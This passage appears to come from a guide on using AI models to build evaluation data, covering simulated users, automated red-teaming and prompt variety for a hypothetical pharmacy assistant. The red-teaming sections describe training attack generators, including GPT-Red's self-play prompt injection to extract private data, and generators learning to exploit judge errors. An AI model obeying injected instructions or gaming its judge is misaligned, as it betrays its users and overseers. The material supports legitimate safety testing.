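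The average also hid differences between groups of users. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were less accurate for the second group, with an average error of 20 percentage points across difficulty levels, compared with 12 for the first.

### The claim that better assistants make worse simulators

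Naous and colleagues report the "surprising finding that better assistants yield worse simulators". They base this on comparing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama assistant with an 8-billion-parameter one, on the six measures in the table above. They count the larger model as better on two measures in the GPT pair and one in the Llama pair. But in their published figures, the larger model is ahead on three measures in each pair, although two of the larger Llama's leads are negligible.

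The results also differ by measure. GPT-4o was much worse than GPT-4o mini at staying in role and ending conversations, but its wording was more varied and it copied less from the intent. The larger Llama assistant kept to its request more often (78% against 55%) but left the user's role more often. It was also worse at predicting real users' messages on PRISM, with a perplexity of 36.3 against 20.8. The two Llama models come from different releases, so they differ in more than size. The claim is more cautious in the paper's discussion section, which describes stronger assistants as "not necessarily better user simulators".

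In a larger comparison, Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, task success and customers' ratings into an index of resemblance to people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. OpenAI's models improved with each generation, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71.2 for GPT-4o and 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Google's scores fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's fell from 66.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59.2 for the later Claude Opus 4. DeepSeek V3.1 scored highest of the models, at 76.0, and UserLM-8b scored 62.0. These results mean an evaluator can't assume that either the newest model or an old, weak one will make the better simulated user, just as capability scores were a poor guide to which models write the best data.

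### Personas and training on human messages

Persona prompting is an easier way to try to make an assistant model more realistic. It gives the simulator a character to play, such as an impatient customer who wants short answers. Zhou and colleagues tested a persona prompt based on their own findings with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for humans. But the share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for humans. The score for overall resemblance to people dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates moved further from those with human customers. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might have worked.

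Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, compared personas with human data by looking at what an assistant learns from each simulator. In this study, published in May 2026, they made four simulators from one 14-billion-parameter model:

- One received only a prompt to act as a user.
- One began each conversation with a real user's first message and then acted as the user.
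- One received a randomly chosen persona as well as the prompt.
- One had further training on users' messages from WildChat, following the UserLM approach.

They then trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, in conversation with each simulator. They used the same judge models to reward good replies and changed only the simulator between copies.

In the human part of the study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. On each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator in 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and in 57.3% of comparisons with the assistant trained with the plain role-playing simulator. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one,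 which is no detectable improvement.

Suh and colleagues did not include the persona simulator in the human study. They tested the assistant trained with it on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations from WildChat in which judge models check each reply against a list of requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. It met 53.6% after training with the plain role-playing simulator, 56.6% with real first messages added, 57.7% with personas added and 61.5% with the WildChat-trained simulator. Personas therefore helped less than training the simulator on human messages. The WildChat simulator may have some advantage on WildBench because both draw on the same kind of users, although the benchmark's conversations were not in the training data.

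Increasing the size of the simulator trained on human data from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the share of requirements that the resulting assistant met from 60.7% to 64.8%. Replacing the model behind the persona simulator with newer and larger ones made no statistically significant difference. The choice of simulator also didn't matter much for mathematics and coding, where success depends less on how the assistant deals with the user.

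These experiments concern training, but one result also matters for testing. In conversations with the plain role-playing simulator, the judge models gave the assistant 68.5 out of 100 before it was trained with that simulator and 88.5 after. An evaluator who tested it only that way would have reported a large improvement that the human participants did not notice. When tested with the WildChat simulator, the same assistant improved by 12 points. That is still a clear gain, so the simulator was probably not the only reason for the inflated result. The same judges had rewarded the assistant during training, and the human study covered only writing.

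Personas can also come from recordings of real users. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, trained a system that turns a recorded conversation into written instructions for any simulator and adds examples of messages from similar users. On a newer version of τ-bench, it reproduced the agent's success rates and types of failure in 483 human conversations more closely than other persona methods did. However, in one of the two ways of using it, the system reads a person's completed conversation before imitating that person on the same task, so some information about the outcome may reach the simulator.

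### Simulators that stay on task

UserLM-8b's main weakness as a test instrument was that it left out information the assistant needed, which its successor, UserLM-2.0, addresses. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on WildChat users' messages, then rewarded it for conveying all parts of the task, stopping at the right time and writing messages that a small detector classed as human. They had to retrain the detector every 25 steps because, against a fixed detector, the simulator got the full reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, unlike real users.

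A simulated conversation counted as valid if it covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly, avoided faults such as copying the instructions, and looked human to at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6-Sol sounded the most natural of the prompted assistants, but only 10.2% of its conversations passed the naturalness part of the test, compared with 71.8% for UserLM-2.0. So even an assistant model much more capable than GPT-4o still doesn't write like a user when simply told to. UserLM-2.0 started from an assistant model, so natural writing doesn't require a base model. However, more than half of its conversations were invalid, and an evaluator would have to filter them out.

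A model that writes like a person can still produce the wrong test result, as Kantharuban and Mueller stress. In Zhou and colleagues' data, GPT-5.1 resembled people more than Gemini 2.5 Flash did overall (73.5 against 61.9). But the agent's success rates with GPT-5.1 differed from its success rates with people by an average of 17 percentage points across difficulty levels, compared with 9 points for Gemini. Its success rates with separate groups of people differed by 8 points. If the pharmacy wants to predict how often its assistant will succeed, it matters more that the success rates match than that the messages sound human.

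A simulator also has to follow its instructions about what to reveal and when. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulators. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the customer had broken at least one instruction, according to a judge model. The most common breach was giving information before the agent asked for it. Giving information early hardly changed the agent's success rate, but it left the agent less to find out. The most expensive simulator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost about 18 cents per conversation and followed all its instructions 78% of the time. Gemma 31B, an open model, cost under 2 cents and followed all of them 85% of the time.

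For the pharmacy, both kinds of error matter. If a simulated parent mentions the child's weight at the start, the test can't show whether the assistant would have asked for it. If the parent never gives the weight even when asked, the assistant may look unhelpful despite asking the right question. The evaluator can give each simulated customer a private list of facts and check every transcript for when each fact came out. Running the same cases with a prompted assistant as the customer, and again with a simulator trained on human messages, would show how much the score depends on the choice of simulator. To find out which result is closer to reality, the evaluator also needs people to play customers. Zhou and colleagues recommend giving them a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and includes both easy and hard cases.

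## Choosing a model to write adversarial prompts

The pharmacy also needs to know how its assistant responds to people who pressure it, such as a customer who wants a prescription medicine without a prescription. A generator for this job has to write prompts on which the target fails, and the prompts have to be varied enough to reveal more than one weakness. They don't have to resemble a typical customer's messages. Generators that get better at causing failures tend to write less varied prompts, and those that write more varied prompts tend to cause fewer failures. Many assistant models also refuse to write some of the prompts.

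### Difficulty and variety

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had Gopher, a DeepMind base model with 280 billion parameters, write questions for a chatbot that ran on the same model. A smaller model judged whether each reply was offensive. The team compared four ways of producing the questions:

- Zero-shot generation gave the generator only the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, and the generator continued the list.
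- Few-shot generation added five earlier questions to the list, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies.
- Supervised learning trained the generator further on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded the generator according to how offensive the judge found the reply, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

Of the half a million zero-shot questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies, although the template contained no instruction to be provocative. The table compares the questions from each method with questions from paid human testers. Self-BLEU measures how much the questions overlap in wording, so a lower figure means more varied wording.

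| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Three-word sequences that were unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
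| Human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Loosening the penalty from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the rate of offensive replies but removed most of the variety in the questions. At 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive reply. A thousand of these questions would produce about 420 failures, but many would be the same failure. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes the same dilemma, in which automated testers often repeat known attack strategies or produce new ones that don't work.

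With the penalty at 0.4, the generator roughly matched the human testers on both difficulty and variety. The comparison favours the generator because it had trained against this chatbot, while the testers had written their questions for other chatbots. The two sources also found different problems. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human testers' data.

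Perez and colleagues needed only a small change to the template to look for a different kind of failure. When they changed the heading to ask for questions about a person's phone number, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number. Some gave a real helpline's number in the wrong context.

### Rewarding novelty as well as success

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the hundredth copy of a successful question as much as the first. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added a reward for novelty:

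reward = success + novelty + randomness − departure from natural text

Success is the judge's toxicity score for the target's reply. A prompt's novelty is higher when it is less like earlier prompts in wording and in meaning, which the team compared using embeddings. The randomness term favours less predictable word choices, and the last term discourages gibberish by penalising text to which the original model assigns low probability.

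The resulting prompts were more varied than those from ordinary reinforcement learning and drew at least as many toxic replies, with more from two targets that follow instructions. When the team tested the terms separately, randomness slightly increased variety in meaning but not in wording, while the novelty terms improved variety. Raising the sampling temperature also increased variety, but much less than rewarding novelty did.

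*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward in two ways. First, the generator only has to keep the judge's average toxicity score above a set level. Beyond that, it earns more reward for novel prompts but not for more toxic replies. Second, the method measures novelty by comparing each new prompt with the 16 most similar earlier prompts instead of all of them.

An example shows why the second change matters. Suppose a generator has written 10,000 prompts and finds an unusual one whose average similarity to them is 0.1, where 1 means identical. If it writes the same prompt again, the average similarity is

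(10,000 × 0.1 + 1) / 10,001 ≈ 0.1001

so the copy earns almost the same novelty reward as the original. Against the 16 nearest prompts, each copy counts for a sixteenth of the average. After 16 copies the average similarity is 1 and the reward for novelty has gone.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods at nearly equal success rates, between 87% and 89%. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 0.037 for variety in wording, the curiosity method 0.570 and DiveR-CT 0.746, where higher means more varied. The average distance in meaning between prompts was 0.031, 0.360 and 0.378 respectively, so most of that gain came from rewarding novelty at all. DiveR-CT had a clearer advantage on a second measure of variety in meaning, scoring 0.110 against 0.076 for the curiosity method. There was still a trade-off between difficulty and variety. When the team lowered the level that replies had to reach,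 DiveR-CT's success rate fell to 49% and its score for variety in wording rose to 0.843.

A generator that learns from a judge can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues rescored the generated prompts with a second judge not used in training. The success rate of ordinary reinforcement learning dropped sharply, while DiveR-CT's dropped less. The choice of training judge also affected which failures the generator found. With a judge that covered more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT found cybersecurity failures that it had not found before.

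Hong and colleagues used a generator with only 137 million parameters to find 196 prompts that supposedly drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with extensive safety training. But the four examples in the body of the paper look like errors by the judge. In one, which the judge rated 94% likely to be toxic, Llama replied that becoming a doctor was unrealistic "as you are a language model". In another, it denied that college football was a real activity. These answers are bad but not toxic, so someone should read a sample of the flagged replies before anyone relies on the count.

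### A general model compared with one trained for the task

These experiments mostly used small generators against small targets. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of models, in more than 600 pairs, and found that more capable generators succeed more often and that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the generator.

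Training a model to write adversarial prompts can make it better at the task than general capability alone would. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator specialising in prompt injection, which OpenAI announced in July 2026. Prompt injection means placing instructions where an AI system will read them and getting it to obey them instead of its developer or user. The instructions may be in the user's own message or in something the system reads while working, such as an email or a web page.

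OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it by self-play, in which a generator and its targets learn by competing. In each round, the generator received a scenario and a goal, such as obtaining private data. It could change only text that a real outsider might control, and it could try drafts on the target before submitting a final one. If the attack broke the rules, the generator received no reward. Otherwise, the generator was rewarded when the target failed, and the target was rewarded for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. The training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

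The team then compared GPT-Red with plain GPT-5.5 and with people, using scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. They replaced the human competitors' attacks with new ones written by the models, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had a single attempt and no access to the target, and considerably better when it could try out its attacks first. GPT-Red did best. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%.

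The special training accounts for only part of that gap, since access to the target also helped GPT-5.5. People are still useful because they may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider, as Wallace and colleagues point out.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of training, because GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 worked under the same conditions. In three independent runs, each model tried ten tasks that involved getting private data out of a coding agent, and could carry lessons from one task to the next. The models progressed at a similar rate on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. An evaluator using only GPT-5.5 could have mistaken the stall for a sign that few weaknesses were left.

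GPT-Red's developers also saw the loss of variety that DeepMind had seen in 2022. In early trials with one target, the generator often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many targets with different strengths led it to look for each target's weaknesses. In a run with nine targets, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others. A varied set of targets, like a reward for novelty, can therefore encourage more varied attacks.

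The pharmacy can't adopt GPT-Red, which OpenAI uses internally. GPT-Red has also had less training on long conversations and on requests for disallowed content, which may matter more for the pharmacy's chat assistant than attacks hidden in web pages. The comparison suggests a cheaper improvement, which is to let a general model see the target's replies and revise its prompts instead of asking it for a finished list.

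### Basing prompts on documented situations

An evaluator can also improve the prompts by giving the generator better material. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues at Google, May 2026) tested this with queries about self-harm and medical advice. The method starts with a three-level tree of topics, each level more specific than the one above. For the pharmacy, one branch might run from medicines in pregnancy to pain relief to ibuprofen in the third trimester.

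A general model proposes the first two levels, and experts review them. A second model, which the team trained on 2,576 expert-written examples, adds the third. The system then searches for published research on each topic and records which occupations, social groups and countries it concerns. Finally, a model writes queries that combine a topic with one of these groups. However, the instructions published for the experiments ask a model to name three groups of people likely to ask about a topic, so the queries may draw less on published evidence than the general method implies.

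The team sent the queries to four unnamed mainstream models and compared the results with two other sets. A general model wrote the generic set from a single instruction, and the human-written queries came from earlier datasets. These are the average failure rates across the four models:

| Source of queries | Self-harm | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Generic synthetic | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Human-written | 7.9% | 23.6% |
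| NodeSyn, two levels of topic | 13.8% | 24.9% |
| NodeSyn, three levels of topic | 16.5% | 29.8% |

On self-harm, the full method found about three times as many failures as the generic queries and twice as many as the human-written ones. The paper's headline figure of five times the human rate comes from one model, which failed on 9.9% of NodeSyn's queries and 1.9% of the human-written ones. Two levels of topics gave most of the improvement over the generic queries, and adding the third raised the average failure rate by 2.7 percentage points, a statistically significant but fairly modest gain.

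Rashid and colleagues suggest that the generic queries worked less well because they were less nuanced. NodeSyn's queries and the human-written ones more often left the risk implicit, and an implicit risk may be harder for a target to recognise than an open request for something dangerous. For the pharmacy, a nurse's question about a patient's dose might therefore be a better test than a message from a customer who announces a plan to misuse a medicine.

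The comparison with human writing is weaker than it looks. The human-written self-harm queries came from research on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media posts, not from experts trying to make a chatbot fail. The judge's rules may also have favoured NodeSyn. The judge could fail a reply on self-harm for leaving out sources of help, even if it contained no dangerous instructions. For one of the four models, queries from the viewpoints of researchers and healthcare professionals contributed most to the failures, and some of the failed replies may have been factual answers that didn't mention a helpline. A medical reply also failed if it gave advice without a disclaimer, even if the advice was sound.

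Reviewers found errors in 60 (8.6%) of a sample of 700 ratings. If errors were equally likely across all ratings, even a perfect model would appear to fail about 8.6% of the time. Several of the measured failure rates are well below that, so errors must be more common in some parts of the data than in others. If they were concentrated in the subtler queries, they could explain part of NodeSyn's advantage.

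### Refusals leave gaps in the test set

Panfilov and colleagues note that safety-trained models typically refuse to take part in red-teaming. DeepMind avoided this problem in 2022 by using a base model, which had not been trained to refuse requests. An evaluator who uses an assistant model should treat its refusals as missing data, because they are rarely spread evenly across topics. The model may write freely about drug interactions but refuse nearly everything about overdoses. It may also agree to write a prompt but leave out whatever made the situation risky.

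Suppose the pharmacy asks for 50 adversarial prompts in each of four categories, and a pharmacist then checks whether each one still contains the intended risk. The figures here are invented:

| Category | Requested | Refused | Written but too mild | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second prescription medicine | 50 | 0 | 3 | 47 |
| Dose for a young child | 50 | 1 | 4 | 45 |
| Medicine without a prescription | 50 | 12 | 10 | 28 |
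| Deliberate overdose | 50 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 50 | 26 | 124 |

The generator's refusal rate is 25% overall but 74% in the overdose category, where only four prompts are usable. A program that keeps requesting prompts until it has 200 would hide this problem by filling the set with prompts from categories the generator refuses less often.

The gap also distorts the score. Suppose the assistant fails on 5% of prompts in each of the first two categories, 10% in the third and 40% in the fourth. With equal numbers of prompts, its overall failure rate would be 15%. With the 124 usable prompts, the expected rate is

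(47 × 5% + 45 × 5% + 28 × 10% + 4 × 40%) / 124 ≈ 7.3%

or about half as high. The assistant would look safer because the generator had avoided the subject it handles worst. There is also a 13% chance (0.6⁴) that it would pass all four overdose prompts, leaving no sign of the problem.

To count refusals, the evaluator needs a record of every request, including those that produced nothing. The evaluator should also search the finished set for apologies and warnings, since a program may save a refusal as if it were a customer's message. The target will probably respond harmlessly to a saved refusal, which adds a meaningless pass to the score.

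Mild prompts are harder to count because they look like valid data. A pharmacist can compare the generated prompts with a few handwritten examples from the same category, without knowing which model wrote which prompt. The pharmacist should check whether the danger is still there rather than how alarming the message sounds, since the NodeSyn results suggest that calmly worded prompts can be harder tests.

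The pharmacy can fill a gap by trying another generator, as the Taiwanese team did when it chose Gemini 3 Pro, or by asking pharmacists to write the missing prompts. It should record which model or person wrote each prompt. If one model writes all the overdose prompts and another writes everything else, a difference in the assistant's scores could come from the writing as well as the subject. The results should give a separate prompt count and failure rate for any category that still has few prompts, so that readers don't assume the test covered it properly.

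### When a weak generator is enough

A weak generator can be enough when the target fails on fairly ordinary questions. Perez and colleagues repeated their zero-shot test with a version of Gopher that had 7 billion parameters instead of 280 billion. Its questions drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the large model, and were more varied (a Self-BLEU of 32.5 against 42.3). With few-shot generation, the small model's rate rose to as much as 13.4%, slightly above the human testers' 11.7%, with hardly any loss of variety. The target chatbot had only a written description of how to behave, not the safety training that current assistants receive, so even a weak generator could find its faults.

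Weak generators are also useful when someone supplies the difficult part. A pharmacist can describe a dangerous combination of medicines and have a cheap model phrase it in 20 ways. A developer can also use a weak generator to check that an earlier fault hasn't returned. Any failure these prompts expose is worth fixing once a person has confirmed it.

A low failure rate on prompts from a weak generator can make an unsafe target look safe. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, zero-shot prompts succeeded against the target 0.1% of the time, while prompts from their trained generator succeeded 87% of the time. Some of those successes may have been errors by the judge, but an evaluator who saw only the zero-shot result would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the target was.

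A strong generator can also make a target look safer than it is if the target has already trained on its prompts. OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red then succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against that model in the competition scenarios. The scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, but it had trained against the same attacker, and a different one might do better. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on the attacks that people had written for the competition. It resisted all of them, apart from one that the judge had wrongly counted as a success. But these attacks predate GPT-5.6, so the people who wrote them could not adapt them to it.

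The pharmacy can check its generator by planting faults in copies of the assistant, much as Bloom's developers gave models known quirks. It might remove the instruction to refer questions about pregnancy from one copy, and make another that gives in only after a customer asks three times. If the generator finds only the first fault, it can still catch obvious mistakes before launch. But if it then finds nothing wrong with the real assistant, the pharmacy will need a stronger generator or human testers to look for subtler mistakes.

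## Prompting for variety and measuring it

Whichever model the pharmacy chooses, it will keep returning to a few typical questions when sent the same template 400 times, a tendency that researchers call mode collapse. A better template prevents much of the repetition, but the evaluator still has to measure what remains and check that the prompts cover the situations that matter.

### Why repeated requests return near-copies

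Each request starts with an empty context, so the generator has no record of its earlier output and draws from the same probabilities every time. In an example from *SimpleStrat*, a method for varying a model's answers, a model playing rock, paper, scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100.

Models also produce near-copies when they write longer texts. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, had GPT-5 mini write exam questions in biology and computer science, five at a time, in 200 separate requests. Of the questions from the last 50 requests, 34% were near-copies of questions from the first 50. The share was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so the model runs out of new ideas much sooner on some subjects than on others.

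Part of the cause is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. People rate or compare replies, and the training rewards the kind of reply they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar-sounding text even when it is no better. They took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful, where "typical" means that a base model gives it a higher probability. If training passes this preference on, then among equally good answers

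assistant's probability of an answer ∝ (base model's probability of it)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the preference for typical text and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the base model. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours outputs that were already common. Suppose 40% of a base model's questions are about painkillers, 30% about antibiotics, 20% about hay fever and 10% about insulin. With γ = 3, the shares become 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%.

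This can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems from a 70-billion-parameter model at successive stages of training, on a scale where 100% is the maximum. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary requests for one poem at a time, the model scored 20.8% after training on example replies and 10.8% after further training on people's preferences, so most of the loss came before the preference training. A base model avoids much of this loss, which is why Base-Refine uses one for its drafts.

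Collapse is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people using the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. Dividing the model's probability by the human one gives a ratio that is above 1 when the model is less varied than people. In the example above, the chance that two prompts share a topic rises from 30% to 49%, a ratio of about 1.6. On three opinion surveys, three of the four small assistant models tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the paper uses similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Further training on human answers moved both high and low ratios closer to 1. The pharmacy could use the same ratio to check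 its generator once it has real messages to compare with.

### What temperature can and cannot change

Raising the temperature makes every word choice less predictable, but only one or two of those choices determine a message's subject, while dozens determine its wording. Suppose that at temperature 1 the generator writes about painkillers 98% of the time and another subject 2% of the time. At temperature 1.5 it still writes about painkillers 93% of the time, although the wording varies more.

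A higher temperature still helps a little. Zhang and colleagues tried settings from 0.4 to 1.4 on poems and found that temperature combined well with a better template, but that the template gave a better balance of variety and quality than temperature did. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that changing the sampling settings did not solve the lack of variety in generated book reviews and code. Some models don't let users change the temperature. Lingo and Chhajer had planned to test it but couldn't with GPT-5 mini.

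### Seed examples

An example shows the generator what a good prompt looks like, but the generator also copies the example's subject and format. When Gupta and colleagues added politically charged examples to Bloom's template, the questions it produced became charged on both sides of the political spectrum. In another experiment, which tested whether models favour their own work, the generator settled on a different but valid kind of scenario when it had no examples. One example made the tests better at drawing out the bias, and more examples of the same kind added little.

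Examples can therefore steer a set of prompts as easily as widen it. The documentation for a newer version of the tool, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, recommends two to five examples that show different sides of the behaviour. The pharmacy could go further and have a program draw three examples at random from a pool of 30 for each request, so that no single example shapes all 400 prompts. The main drawback is the time the pharmacist would need to write the pool.

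Examples may differ on the surface but still follow the same pattern. Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, had GPT-5.6 Terra write mathematics tutoring conversations from real examples and scenarios. They compared how often one kind of move followed another, such as a hint after a mistake. On a scale where 0 means identical patterns, the generated conversations scored 0.367 against real ones, while real conversations scored 0.063 against one another. A set of pharmacy conversations could likewise cover 20 medicines while every customer asks a question, gets an answer and leaves.

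### Topics, attributes and personas

A program can pick topics such as "storing insulin" from a list and insert them in the template, so that the evaluator, not the generator, decides how often each one comes up. *SimpleStrat* similarly divides the possible answers into groups and samples across them. This improved coverage up to fivefold on questions with many correct answers.

Chen, Waheed and colleagues (*On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, 2024) tested topic lists on a much larger scale. They extracted 620,000 topics from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write textbook-style passages about them, and trained small language models on the passages. To measure variety, they had a model sort random samples of ten passages into groups. Data from 300,000 topics was generally more varied than data from 100,000. When they raised the number of passages per topic from 10 to 30, variety first rose and then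 levelled off or fell. The trained models' performance followed the same pattern. It is therefore better to use a long list of topics with a few prompts for each than a short list with many prompts per topic.

The team then compared four templates:

- The first gave only a topic and some keywords.
- Another added a style, such as a blog post or an academic textbook.
- A third added a persona as well, which GPT-4o picked from a random selection.
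- The last offered several topics at once and let GPT-4o combine them.

The template with one topic, a style and a persona produced the most varied data, and the models trained on it performed best. Offering several topics reduced variety, possibly because GPT-4o kept making similar combinations. That suggests using a program to draw the combinations and giving the generator only the result.

Each persona in these training texts described the intended reader, but a persona in a test prompt describes the writer, so the evidence for using personas in test prompts is indirect. Personas also don't guarantee realism, as Zhou and colleagues found with their simulated customer.

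A few attributes can produce many combinations. Eight topics, five kinds of customer, four situations and two styles give 320. Some combinations make no sense, such as a toddler's parent asking about the toddler's contraceptive pill, and someone has to remove them. Asthana and colleagues point out that a hand-made list also covers only what its author thought of.

### More than one generator

Different models repeat different answers, so mixing them adds some variety. Chen and colleagues found a slight gain from mixing four. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 open models for 50 answers to each of 1,000 open-ended requests. They scored each set by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a share of the highest possible total. The best single model scored 23.8%, and splitting the answers between the best two raised this to 25.6%. Choosing the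 best model for each request would have given 33.0%, but nobody knows in advance which model that is. A router they trained to predict it reached 26.3%.

The pharmacy could split each topic between two generators for almost no extra money. Each model's recognisable style can make scores unfair, and splitting the topics also dilutes that style. Giving each model its own topics would lose this benefit.

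### Asking for several prompts at once

A request for one prompt tends to return the most typical prompt. A request for five tends to return a typical list, and the items on a typical list differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
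| A list of five | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| A list of five with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

The plain list accounted for nearly all the improvement for jokes but made hardly any difference for stories. Liu and colleagues also got their most varied sets by asking for all the answers in one request.

Lists have two drawbacks. Quality falls when a list is too long, so Zhang and colleagues asked for five items in difficult tasks and 20 in simple ones. Separate lists also repeat one another, because the model doesn't see its earlier lists when it writes a new one. All the repetition that Lingo and Chhajer measured came from requests for five items at a time.

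Including the earlier prompts in the template and asking for something different deals with the second drawback. If each prompt is 25 tokens long and the pharmacy asks for five at a time, showing every earlier prompt adds about 395,000 tokens over the set of 400, which costs little. But the total grows with the square of the number of prompts. For 10,000 prompts it would be about 250 million tokens, so a larger project has to show only a selection of the earlier prompts.

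### Verbalized Sampling

The last row of the table shows what Zhang and colleagues call Verbalized Sampling. With this template, the user asks for five responses, each with the probability that the model would assign to it. The user can also ask for unusual responses, for example only those with a probability below 0.10. Asking for a range of answers with probabilities is meant to make the model reproduce the range it learned as a base model.

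In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one piece at a time. Lowering the probability limit in the template increased variety further. In a comparison of one model's training stages, the method kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety, while single requests kept about a quarter. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The basic method also lowered writing quality somewhat, and more so with the smaller models.

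Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each method, and trained three small models on them. The small models averaged 32.8% on real problems before training, 30.6% after training on problems written one at a time, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling. Asking for a list again accounted for much of the gain. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain request for a list, or worse. Verbalized Sampling adds only a few words to the request, so the pharmacy can try both on 50 prompts and keep whichever works better.

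The stated probabilities mean little. When Lingo and Chhajer checked 1,000 packaging ideas, those with higher stated probabilities were only very slightly closer to the typical idea (the correlation between stated probability and distance from the average was −0.065). The probability limit can also harm a test of ordinary use, because a template that excludes likely questions may exclude the ones customers ask most, such as whether to take ibuprofen with food. Asking for unusual prompts makes more sense when the aim is to find failures.

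### Dynamic Context Evolution

Lingo and Chhajer combined several of these methods in a procedure called Dynamic Context Evolution. Each request asks for five ideas with probabilities, and a program discards any idea with a stated probability of 0.10 or more. The program then discards any remaining idea whose embedding has a similarity above 0.85 to that of an idea already accepted. Finally, it rewrites the template for the next request. The new template lists the ten latest ideas and five from the most crowded areas to avoid, and shows how many ideas each category has. It also includes one of four instructions in turn: fill the emptiest categories, reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from another industry, or obey an extreme constraint.

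The team tested the parts separately on packaging ideas. In this table, a cluster is a group of related ideas that a program found after 200 requests, so more clusters suggest a wider range.

| Method | Near-copies late in the run | Clusters in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 5.6% | 2 |
| Probabilities only | 3.2% | 14 |
| Discarding near-copies only | 0% | 9 |
| Changing template only | 2.8% | 17 |
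| Changing template, discarding near-copies | 0% | 19 |
| All three | 0% | 18 |

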